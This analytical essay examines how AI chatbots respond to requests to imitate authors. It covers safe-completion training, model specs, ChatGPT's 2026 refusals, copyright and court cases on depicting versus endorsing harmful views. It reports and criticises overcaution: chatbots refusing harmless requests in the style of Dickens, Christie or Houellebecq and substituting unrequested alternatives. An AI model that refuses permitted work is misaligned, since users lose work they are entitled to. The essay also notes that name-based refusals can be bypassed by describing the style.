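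Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with another model grading the answers. In one comparison, they used two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version gave safe answers more often when the user's purpose was unclear, and about as often when the purpose was plainly harmless or plainly malicious, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version only refused.

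The other comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the first of OpenAI's main models to have the new training. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Of its unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% had the potential for moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so these improvements can't all be credited to the training.

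Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy supported the general result. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. When the models differed only in training, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This is good evidence that training on outputs can make a model more helpful without making it less safe, at least where the danger lies in instructions. It is weaker evidence about fiction. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, where less detail makes an answer safer. A scene in the manner of Houellebecq usually contains no dangerous detail to leave out. If the problem is the narrator's contempt, removing it produces a different scene. Llama's scene of friends singing in the park could receive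 some reward under this method as a constructive alternative. A proper Houellebecq scene would receive more, but only if the safety scoring system rated it acceptable.

That system receives the request as well as the answer, so it has the author's name. If it gave lower safety scores to harmless texts written for requests that named Houellebecq, the model would learn to avoid writing them. A developer could test for this by having the system score the same text several times with a different name in the request each time.

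Other developers have kept more of the old approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on safe and informative responses, but its own method keeps the boundary between requests a model answers and requests it refuses, and changes what the model offers when it refuses. A model using this method would still have refused Gallimard, but with a better explanation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

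OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. When it revised the document in early 2025, it wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the new version was meant to cover every reason its models should have for refusing. It also promised that people could explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Users can check a refusal against a complete list of reasons. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that version had tiers for prohibited, restricted and sensitive content, which are all categories of material rather than of author.

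OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from guidelines that context can override. In an example very close to a style request, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The hard rules still apply. By the same reasoning, a request to write like Céline should allow slang and disgust, but not a call to attack Jews.

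OpenAI also wants its models to assume good faith. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would violate the Spec by insisting that the user first justify the company ethically. Tobacco companies have a worse reputation than most novelists, so it would be odd for a model to help with the business plan but lecture someone who asked for a page of Houellebecq. OpenAI says it imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it thinks they are necessary across the broad range of people who use its models. It admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is evidence of what the company intends and not of what ChatGPT does.

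In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. That standard is based on content, although an author's name could still count as evidence about consequences. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how the conversation, stored memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. The name in a style request is part of that context, and it usually describes the requested text.

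In the revised Spec, OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the user's, which OpenAI considers a threat to human agency. The warning applies to Gallimard's case, since giving a publisher a cheerful scene in the park when he asked for Houellebecq comes close to that. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed comparison of the old and new versions by a blogger who covers AI, includes the passage. Mowshowitz found the new version similar overall, with the most important limits unchanged, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A tribute to Céline in his own style would be one.

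*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

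Explicit rules and good character both allow a model to judge a request by its content, but they are likely to fail differently. Outsiders could easily test a rule that an author's reputation is never a sufficient reason to refuse, using matched pairs of requests that differ only in the author named. A model that relies on good character could deal sensibly with a request that no rule anticipated, but it could also have absorbed a prejudice against an author from its training data, and users would have no specific rule to point to. OpenAI similarly argues for explicit rules on the grounds that if a model were told only to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what it should refuse, and the model would end up deciding.

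### Descriptions and respected names

A user can often replace a banned name with a description of the style, as ChatGPT itself did with Steinbeck. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, reports that when a tester asked for Stephen King, ChatGPT offered an original piece built on "small-town dread". OpenAI was facing several copyright lawsuits at the time. If the aim is to protect King's rights, the substitution makes sense because the new piece is further from his work.

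If a ban on requests that name certain authors is meant to prevent harm, users can defeat it by describing the author instead. Someone who can't get a sermon in al-Awlaki's voice can ask for one by a fluent, friendly American preacher who believes that Muslims have a duty to fight the United States. Everything that made the original request dangerous is still there. The imitation may be flatter, but the sermon can still urge people to violence.

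The ban stopped 5 more of the 50 breaches than the output check did. If more than 5 of those 50 users get their text by describing the style instead, the ban stops fewer breaches than the check and still causes hundreds more wrongful refusals. People with a harmful purpose probably have more reason to try again than a student who wanted a paragraph of Céline for a class. A company could use both, but the ban would then stop at most 5 more breaches, the ones the check misses.

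Content-based rules are also stricter than author-based ones in some cases, because they don't excuse harmful content when a request names a respected author. Agatha Christie's murderers often use poison, and a request for a Christie scene about a poisoning is almost always innocent. An input check that relied on her reputation would let it through. But if the chemist in the scene explains which drug to buy, how much to use and how to hide it from a doctor, the scene contains operational content. Yuan and colleagues note that people disguise malicious requests as coursework or security research, then push the model towards materials and quantities. Naming a much-loved novelist would disguise such a request equally well.

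False alarms create a further risk with respected authors. At a breach rate of 0.5%, about four flags in five are false, and a reviewer who sees one harmless Christie pastiche after another may start to approve them without reading. Reading them properly wouldn't take long, because a scene that gives a working dose of poison and a way to conceal it is easy to tell from a harmless one in which the detective notices a smell of bitter almonds.

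## The case for restricting names to protect authors

A scene that could not hurt any reader might still wrong the author whose name or style it uses. Supporters of rights-based rules would restrict names for that reason alone, so they would protect Agatha Christie at least as firmly as Céline.

Authors have an interest in protecting their copyright and sales, controlling how businesses use their name and likeness, and not having other people's words attributed to them. Suppose a publisher uses a chatbot to write a ghost story in the manner of Stephen King. If the story reuses scenes and sentences from one of King's novels, the publisher probably infringes his copyright, even if his name appears nowhere. If the story is new but the publisher advertises it with King's photograph, the publisher is using his identity to sell it. If the cover names King as the author, it deceives readers and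 makes him answerable for prose he didn't write.

Now suppose the publisher instead sells an original, honestly labelled ghost story that appeals to King's readers and costs a dollar. King may still lose sales, and whether that loss wrongs him is the hardest question about style requests.

### ChatGPT's change of July 2026

ChatGPT used to imitate living authors on request. For *We asked ChatGPT to write like Marian Keyes* (The Irish Times, 2024), it wrote passages in the style of Keyes, John Boyne and Paul Howard, and the three writers rated them.

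The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reconstructs when ChatGPT began refusing to imitate authors. On 15 July 2026, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots, based on 35 responses. ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently. By 27 July, it was refusing Ars Technica's requests to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway as well as J.K. Rowling. The restriction therefore began with living authors before the audit and seems to have spread to dead authors within the following two weeks.

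Of the other four chatbots, only Perplexity, like ChatGPT, refused to imitate a living author and offered something else. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added caveats about originality. Google's Gemini complied without any caveat, although publishers were suing Google too, so a lawsuit alone doesn't lead a company to refuse. If No Latency divided its 35 responses equally, each chatbot gave seven, which is enough to notice a habit of always refusing but not a modest difference in refusal rates.

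The Next Web inferred that OpenAI had extended its restriction from living authors to any author whose work is still in copyright. The main evidence is a test in Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, in which ChatGPT declined to imitate Agatha Christie because her works "are still under copyright". That is only partly true. Because Christie died in 1976, British copyright on her books lasts until the end of 2046, but American copyright has expired on those she published before 1931, including *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*.

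Dickens doesn't fit the explanation. He died in 1870 and anyone may reprint his novels, so ChatGPT could lawfully have recited all of *Great Expectations*. Yet it avoided writing a new passage in his style.

The rule also seems to have missed authors whose work is still under copyright. After the July reports, SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers* reported that, among Malaysian novelists and poets, ChatGPT refused to imitate Ahadiat Akashah but still imitated Ramlee Awang Murshid, A. Samad Said and Hilal Asyraf, all of whom are alive and own copyrights. An incomplete list of names could explain this pattern, as could a model that had learned to avoid imitating famous writers but did so inconsistently. Some of the pattern may also be chance. OpenAI did not explain the change to Ars Technica.

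Lawsuits are still the most likely motive. One complaint against OpenAI cites ChatGPT's "uncanny ability to generate text similar to" copyrighted work, and refusing style requests gives future plaintiffs fewer examples. But authors are also suing over the books that OpenAI copied for training, and a refusal in 2026 can't undo that copying. OpenAI gave up little for this protection. In Engadget's test, after refusing, ChatGPT offered a mystery with the qualities Christie is known for, and Engadget thought the refusal looked more like a disclaimer than a firm no.

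OpenAI began giving paying users a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, according to its release notes, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. No Latency and Ars Technica may therefore have tested different models, which could also explain why their results differ. These July results may no longer hold, because OpenAI has since put GPT-6 into ChatGPT and plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from its chats on 23 December.

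### OpenAI's written rule on creators

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while still trying to be helpful. Users can't override this rule. OpenAI illustrates it with requests for the lyrics of a copyrighted song and for help getting past a newspaper's paywall. Both users want text that already exists, so neither example shows how a model should handle a request for new text in Steinbeck's style.

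OpenAI called that version's list of situations in which a model should hold back "currently comprehensive". The Next Web found no written rule against imitating authors in the December version either. OpenAI's release notes for the August and October 2026 updates don't mention one. According to the October notes, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, but that guidance concerned the model's own way of writing. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that style should now depend more on what users prefer, which if anything favours a user who wants prose in Steinbeck's style.

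So when ChatGPT refuses a style request, it is either applying the rule on creators more broadly than it is written or following an instruction that OpenAI hasn't announced. This matters even to people who support the restriction, because an author can't tell whether the rule covers them, and a user who is refused Dickens's style can't point to text showing that the refusal was a mistake.

### Artists and studios

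OpenAI restricted the imitation of artists before it restricted the imitation of writers. Its image generator DALL·E 3 declines requests for images in the style of a living artist. This restriction doesn't match the term of copyright. OpenAI's published prompts include one for a "Picasso-inspired" cat. Picasso died in 1973, but his work remains in copyright in France until the end of 2043.

When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, users made huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI said at the time that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. The distinction is odd under copyright law, because studios own copyrights just as people do. It is also hard to apply, since Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who did much to shape its style, was alive and could have counted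 as an individual artist.

The distinction makes more sense as a way to protect people's livelihoods. An illustrator who works alone may depend on commissions that a cheap imitation could replace, whereas a studio mainly sells films. The same aim would explain why OpenAI let people imitate dead artists, who have no commissions to lose, but not why ChatGPT avoided imitating Dickens.

### Why copyright doesn't cover a style

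US copyright protects an author's particular expression, including the words and sometimes a detailed plot or a well-developed character. It doesn't protect ideas, methods or a general writing style. Stephen King can stop someone from selling unauthorized copies of *The Shining*, but other novelists are free to write about dread in small towns.

An imitation can still infringe if it becomes "substantially similar" to a particular work. Anyone may use Christie's methods, such as setting a murder in a quiet village with a handful of suspects and having a detective gather them in the drawing room at the end. A story in which a stranger lures ten guilty people to an island, where they die one by one in the order of a nursery rhyme, is much closer to *And Then There Were None*. If it also followed that novel's scenes and characters closely, it could infringe even without repeating a sentence.

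Courts do give style some weight. In 1987 a federal court in New York ruled for the artist Saul Steinberg, whose famous *New Yorker* cover showed a few blocks of Manhattan in detail and the rest of the world as a narrow strip beyond them. The poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* showed a similar view facing the other way, and some of its buildings closely matched his. The judge treated style as part of expression, so the similar style counted against the film company. But the company lost because its poster took so much from that one drawing, not because it resembled Steinberg's work in general.

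To prevent this kind of infringement, a developer would need an output check that compares the generated text with existing works. Checking the request for names is a poor substitute because it blocks the village mystery if the user mentions Christie, but allows the story of ten guests on the island if the user leaves her name out.

Defenders of a stricter rule can reply that the law came to tolerate imitation when a good imitation took a skilled person many hours. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that no one could before imitate individual creators' styles so well and so cheaply.

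### Whether imitations can compete with authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested the quality and cost of such imitations. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words imitating a prize-winning author. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage to be written. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

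The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's works. They left out the passages on which they had based the writing tasks, so that the model couldn't repeat them.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees compared pairs of excerpts, one by AI and one by a human, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt or, when also shown a passage by the real author, the one that better captured that author's style. The writers never judged their own work. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

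Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If p is the probability that a reader picks the AI excerpt, their ratio works out as

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The square arises because every win for one excerpt is also a loss for the other. An odds ratio of 8.16, the experts' result for style after fine-tuning, means that they picked the AI excerpt about 74% of the time. Converted in this way, the main results are:

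| Who judged, and what | Chose the AI excerpt when the model was only prompted | Chose the AI excerpt after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |

The experts clearly disliked what the models wrote from instructions alone, while general readers slightly preferred its quality. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI. Readers preferred its style to the human imitators' for 29 of the 30 authors. The researchers found no verbatim passages and little overlap with the original texts, so word-for-word copying doesn't explain this preference. An AI detector that recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts recognised only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan, 2026), an interview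 about the study, reports that several of the writers lost confidence that they could recognise AI text.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The comparison leaves out the human work of turning raw text into a publishable novel, and the models of the time could produce convincing passages but couldn't sustain a plot over 100,000 words.

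The human excerpts came from people imitating Rushdie, not from Rushdie. The experiment is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than a talented young writer can, but not that readers would choose the imitation over a new novel by the author. The readers also didn't know that a machine had written half of what they read, and the researchers accept that knowing this might change the readers' preferences. On the other hand, all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better from instructions alone.

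Even a perfect imitation wouldn't infringe copyright merely by being good, but it matters in court because it bears on whether training the model was legal. Developers copied millions of books to train their models, and American law may excuse that copying as fair use, depending partly on how it affects the market for those books. The US Copyright Office has argued that a flood of similar AI-generated books could count as harm to that market even if none of them copies anything. It calls this "market dilution" and admits that the idea is "uncharted territory".

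Judges disagree about the dilution theory. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted the theory and described the evidence that authors would need. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week, Judge William Alsup rejected the theory and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria suspected that famous authors such as Agatha Christie would lose few sales and that unknown writers would suffer more. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results count against his suspicion, because the voices their models imitated so well belonged to celebrated authors.

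They suggest a compromise in which developers could train general models on copyrighted books if they stopped the models from imitating individual authors, except in parody. For example, a model could refuse requests for writing "in the style of" an author. This is the best legal argument for ChatGPT's new behaviour. By blocking some lawful outputs, OpenAI might strengthen its case that copying books for training was fair use.

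But refusing names would do little to prevent dilution. Chhabria's own example was a machine-written romance novel that imitated no particular author, and a chatbot can produce thousands of those without an author's name in the prompt. Users can also get around refusals by rephrasing, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. The best imitations in the experiment came from models the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Their training prompts included the author's name, but a code word would probably have worked just as well, and a filter for famous names wouldn't catch it. ChatGPT's refusals apply to prompted imitation, which experts found far less convincing.

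The researchers also suggest requiring clear labels on AI-generated books. Labels would let users ask for any style, but readers might still buy the AI-generated version because it was cheaper.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, takes a stricter view of imitation than copyright law does. In guidance quoted by The Next Web, it discourages writers from using AI to imitate another author's "unique styles, voices, or other distinctive attributes" and warns that doing so could lead to claims of infringement and unfair competition. This is a reasonable standard for people who publish books. It applies less strongly to someone who asks for a page in Stephen King's style to read at home, or to a student who compares a Hemingway pastiche with Hemingway's own writing, because neither is selling anything.

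### A person's name on advice they never gave

"Expert Review", a feature of the writing assistant Grammarly, let paying users submit a draft and receive AI-generated comments "inspired" by particular experts. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, the experts ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to obscure academics, some of them dead, and none appears to have given permission. Copyright plays little part in the dispute over the feature.

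One of them was the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, who learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name. On 11 March 2026 she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in federal court in New York, as Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reports. Superhuman withdrew the feature. In March the case was still a proposed class action, so the court had not yet allowed Angwin to sue on behalf of the other experts, and her claims had not gone to trial.

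The complaint alleges that Superhuman used hundreds of people's names in a commercial product without their consent, which would be objectionable even if every comment had been excellent. It also alleges false attribution. *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* reports that the suit accuses the company of using the experts' published work to produce advice that they "did not give". Angwin also complains in *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) that the edits under her name made sentences worse and more complex.

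Angwin's complaint concerned her reputation, which a poor imitation threatened more than a good one, whereas the worry about competition is that a good imitation will reduce a novelist's sales. A developer therefore can't protect both just by making its imitations less accurate. If it replaces King's style with something flatter and leaves his name on the result, it may save him some sales but damage his reputation.

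Superhuman also chose the experts and used their names to sell its product. In a style request, the user supplies the name, and the answer needn't repeat it. A chatbot company that advertised a "Stephen King mode" would be much closer to Superhuman's position. It could avoid that by asking King's permission before using his name in the product, while still letting users mention him in their requests.

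False attribution usually happens after the text has left the chatbot. The book that someone sold under Julien Blanc-Gras's name would not have harmed him if it had stayed in a private folder. A chatbot can't see what a user later does with a story, but sometimes the request shows that the user plans to sell it under a false name. A user who asks for a ghost story like Stephen King's is asking for a style. If the same user also asks for "by Stephen King" on the title page and a sales description for an online shop, the chatbot can write the story and leave out the false byline.

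## How courts tell depiction from endorsement

A content-based rule against endorsing hatred or violence works only if someone can tell whether a text endorses what it shows. If that required knowing who wrote the text, the rule would also depend on the author's reputation. Courts have had to make this judgment about novels, songs, broadcasts and placards, and they have mostly based it on the text and the setting in which people encountered it.

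### The trial of Madame Bovary

In January 1857 Gustave Flaubert stood trial in Paris for offending public and religious morals with *Madame Bovary*, his novel about a country doctor's wife who has two affairs, runs into debt and poisons herself. The prosecutor, Ernest Pinard, objected to several sensual passages. He also complained that nobody in the book was in a position to condemn Emma Bovary. Her husband still adores her, the priest is a fool, and the narrator never says that adultery is wrong.

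Flaubert's way of telling the story made it hard to judge whether the novel endorsed adultery. After Emma first sleeps with Rodolphe, she looks in the mirror and tells herself she has a lover. The next sentences describe the joys of love she is about to possess at last and the marvellous world of passion and ecstasy she is entering. They present Emma's thoughts in the narrator's grammar, without quotation marks or "she thought", a technique critics call free indirect style. Pinard took the passage as the novel's glorification of adultery. If the thoughts are Emma's, the passage shows a woman who got her idea of love from romantic novels, and the affair soon goes stale.

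Flaubert's lawyer, Jules Sénard, replied that the book as a whole makes vice horrifying, since Emma dies in agony. The court acquitted Flaubert. It disliked his realism and thought some passages deserved blame, but found that they were few in a long work and that he hadn't written the book merely to gratify the senses.

The author's character did come up. Sénard talked at length about Flaubert's respectable family, and the court noted that Flaubert declared his respect for morality. But his family's respectability doesn't show whose thoughts the mirror passage reports. Readers work that out from its wording and from what happens next.

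### The stance a text conveys

In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the American critic Wayne Booth used the term "implied author" for the author that readers infer from the choices in a text, such as its emphasis, its targets of ridicule and its ending. The implied author may differ from both the living writer and the narrator. In Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), the narrator cheerfully recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food, while the implied author is appalled at how the rich treat the poor. Readers can see this without a biography of Swift because the narrator lists several sensible reforms and dismisses them. Booth called a narrator unreliable when the narrator's values differ from the implied author's.

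The idea suits machine-written pastiche well, because a page a chatbot writes in the style of Céline still has an implied author. A reader can consider whether they are meant to share the narrator's contempt or observe it.

Booth's term doesn't guarantee an answer, however, because two readers can infer different authors from the same page. One of his examples was Céline's novel *Journey to the End of the Night*. Booth thought its narrator was so persuasive, and so hard to separate from the book's outlook, that readers had no firm basis for judging him. Booth considered this a moral fault.

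### New Zealand's test of promotion

New Zealand's 1993 censorship law bans any publication that "promotes or supports, or tends to promote or support" certain acts, including torture and the sexual exploitation of children. In *Moonen v Film and Literature Board of Review* (2000), the Court of Appeal reviewed a ban on a book and photographs that sexualised boys. The court held that depicting an act promotes or supports it only if something about the way the publication presents the act has that effect. It sent the case back to the Board to apply that test.

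The creator's intention and the work's artistic merit are irrelevant under this test. *Knowing Where to Draw the Line*, a University of Otago study of art censorship, explains that the censor must favour freedom of expression in marginal cases. Satire is not automatically exempt. In a 2005 case about *Visitor Q*, a grotesque Japanese film about a family, the Court of Appeal accepted that even an absurdly exaggerated picture of moral corruption can tend to promote what it shows.

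"Promote" is still a vague word. When the Board assessed a catalogue of Keith Haring's art in 1999, it looked for titillation, provocation or excitement, or even a suggestion of "grooviness". The Classification Office also considered two sadomasochistic photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe that a Wellington gallery wanted to show. It accepted that they showed acts listed in the statute but concluded that they supported Mapplethorpe's art and not the acts. The Otago study calls this reasoning flimsy. It would have been much less convincing for an unknown photographer, so the Office came close to adding an exception for famous artists to a content-based rule.

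### A broadcast considered as a whole

In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights considered a news item that consisted largely of racist talk. The journalist Jens Olaf Jersild had interviewed three members of a Copenhagen group called the Greenjackets for Danish public television in 1985. He cut more than five hours of interview to a few minutes, in which the young men called black people animals and described throwing paint in an immigrant's face. Danish courts convicted the three under a law against racial insults. They also convicted Jersild of aiding and abetting them and fined him 1,000 kroner, because he had sought out the remarks, kept the crude ones and, in the courts' view, broadcast them without proper counterbalance.

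The European Court of Human Rights considered whether the item as a whole "appeared from an objective point of view" to have the purpose of spreading racist ideas. It decided by twelve votes to seven that it did not, and that Denmark had violated Jersild's freedom of expression. The programme had introduced the Greenjackets as extremist youths and explored their social background. Jersild had brought up their criminal records and answered one racist claim by mentioning black Americans with important jobs. The item was part of a serious news programme for well-informed viewers. The Court did not require an explicit reminder that racism is immoral.

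The Court said that freedom of expression did not protect the Greenjackets' remarks but did protect the programme that broadcast them. The difference did not depend on anyone's reputation. According to four of the dissenting judges, a journalist who broadcast the remarks approvingly would have had no protection either.

Those four, who included the Court's president, thought that Jersild needed to add at least a clear statement of disapproval. They had watched the film, and the only distance they found between him and the speakers was in a few "cryptic remarks". The other three dissenters thought it optimistic to expect viewers to recoil, since many people look for a scapegoat in hard times. Pinard had made a similar complaint about *Madame Bovary*, but the dissenters had a better case because the people the Greenjackets insulted were real and some were probably watching. Even so, explicit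 disapproval is weak evidence of what a text conveys. A propagandist can add a disapproving sentence to anything, and readers may skip the corrections if a novelist keeps interrupting a hateful narrator to make them.

### A novel that makes its own accusation

Attributing a statement to a fictional character doesn't always protect the author from liability for it. Mathieu Lindon's 1998 novel *Jean-Marie Le Pen on Trial* follows a young far-right militant on trial for a racist murder and asks how much of the blame belongs to Le Pen, the real-life leader of France's National Front. Lindon based it on murders that supporters of the party committed in 1995, according to JURIST's *Europe rights court upholds defamation conviction of French author* (2007). Le Pen and his party sued, and French courts convicted Lindon and his publisher of defamation.

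The courts didn't hold Lindon responsible for everything his characters said. They went through the novel passage by passage, checking whether it depicted each accusation without endorsing it. They concluded that three passages endorsed the accusations, including one that called Le Pen the chief of a gang of killers and another that called him a vampire who lived partly on his voters' blood. The invented trial was a "vector for direct criticism" of a real man, in a phrase quoted in the Human Rights Law Centre's *To What Extent is it Acceptable to Limit Freedom of Expression*.

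In *Lindon, Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions by thirteen votes to four. It also upheld the conviction of Serge July, who ran the newspaper *Libération*, for publishing a petition in which nearly a hundred writers repeated the passages and denied that they were defamatory. Jersild's programme had kept its distance from the words it repeated, whereas the petition defended them.

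Defamation law is a rights-based restriction because it protects the person a text accuses, but the courts' method for identifying the novel's stance would work equally well for a rule against endorsing violence. The method is imprecise, however. Rozakis, Bratza and colleagues (2007), in their dissent in *Lindon, Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v. France*, pointed out that the number of defamatory passages kept falling. Le Pen's side had complained of six, and the trial court found four. Judges who had the complete novel and plenty of time still disagreed about which speeches expressed the novel's own view.

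### A rapper and his characters

Several feminist groups took the French rapper Orelsan to court over songs he had performed in 2009, in which the narrators insult women and threaten them with violence. A Paris court convicted him in 2013, but the Versailles court of appeal acquitted him in February 2016. It held that the narrators were invented characters, disillusioned young men whose lives are going badly, and that Orelsan's distance from them was evident. It also took into account that rap is often brutal and provocative. A first-person threat in a rap song is less likely to be sincere than the same threat in a letter.

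The judges added that Orelsan had never defended his characters' views in interviews or in court, which is evidence from outside the songs. If he had told an interviewer that his narrators were right about women, the acquittal would have been harder to justify, even though the lyrics would have been the same. The judgment is therefore good support for reading a narrator as a character, but weaker support for ignoring the author altogether. When a chatbot writes a pastiche, there is no such interview to consult, because the author named in the request didn't write it.

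### Other people's statements in British terrorism law

British law has a defence for people who publish statements they don't endorse. *Part 1 Offences* (2006), the first part of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as encouraging the public to commit terrorism. Glorifying a terrorist act can count as indirect encouragement, but only if people could reasonably infer that they should do something similar in present circumstances, so a ballad praising Guy Fawkes is presumably legal. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) gives the example of circulating a picture of Brenton Tarrant, who murdered Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, and calling him a "hero". The court must consider the whole statement and how and where the person published it.

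If the statement doesn't meet this standard, there is no offence, even if the publisher wanted to encourage terrorism. If it does, a publisher who intended to encourage terrorism can't use the defence. Someone who was only reckless about the risk can escape conviction by showing that the statement neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement, and that this was clear in the circumstances, so private disagreement isn't enough if the audience couldn't have known about it.

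The government's explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* give news broadcasters as an example of who the defence of non-endorsement should cover. A novelist with a terrorist narrator might also rely on it. But nobody knows how clear the lack of endorsement has to be, because twenty years after the Act, the Independent Reviewer could find no reported case in which the defence had arisen.

*R v ABJ (Appellant); R v BDN (Appellant)*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in February 2026, is relevant to how courts treat quotations. It concerned a related offence, expressing support for a banned organisation while being reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. One defendant, BDN, stood outside Downing Street in October 2023 with a placard. One side called Hamas "the vanguard of the Resistance" and credited the words to the historian Avi Shlaim. The other read "You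 won't destroy HAMAS" and credited Tony Blair. BDN also used a loudhailer to express his own support for "the physical force resistance in Palestine".

The Court unanimously held that the offence is compatible with freedom of expression. Whether words support an organisation depends on how people would naturally and reasonably have understood them in the circumstances. Sharing one of the organisation's aims isn't enough, so someone can call for a Palestinian state without supporting Hamas. The case had not yet gone to trial, so no jury had decided what the placard conveyed.

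On this approach, a quotation's source is only one part of its setting. Blair's name doesn't prove that BDN opposed Hamas, and Goebbels's name wouldn't prove that a Facebook user admired the Nazis. For the offence to apply, Hamas has to be on a government list of organisations that people may not support, but a jury still has to decide whether the defendant's words supported it.

### Instructions from an invented killer

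Some texts are dangerous whether or not they endorse what they describe. In 1983 Paladin Press, an American publisher, released *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. Its author used the name Rex Feral and wrote as an experienced assassin. Paladin's owner later told *60 Minutes* that the book had started as a crime novel by a Florida housewife. In 1993 James Perry, who had ordered the manual from Paladin's catalogue, followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland for money. The victims' families sued Paladin for helping him.

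American law protects abstract arguments that crime or violence is justified, unless they incite imminent lawless action that is likely to follow. The trial judge thought this protected the book *Hit Man* and dismissed the case, but an appeals court reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). Judge Luttig, who wrote the opinion, distinguished teaching that violence is morally right, which the law protects, from teaching someone how to carry it out. Paladin had advertised the book "for academic study only!", but Luttig held that a few disclaimers could not change how anyone would understand the detailed instructions that followed.

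Feral turned out to be a housewife, but the book's correct instructions worked as well as they would have if a real assassin had written them.

Luttig rejected Paladin's warning that a ruling against it would endanger any film or novel that someone might copy. He wrote that the context of almost any book, film or song would rule out an inference that the publisher wanted to assist a crime. A novelist can depict a murder, and even glamorize it, without preparing anyone to commit one.

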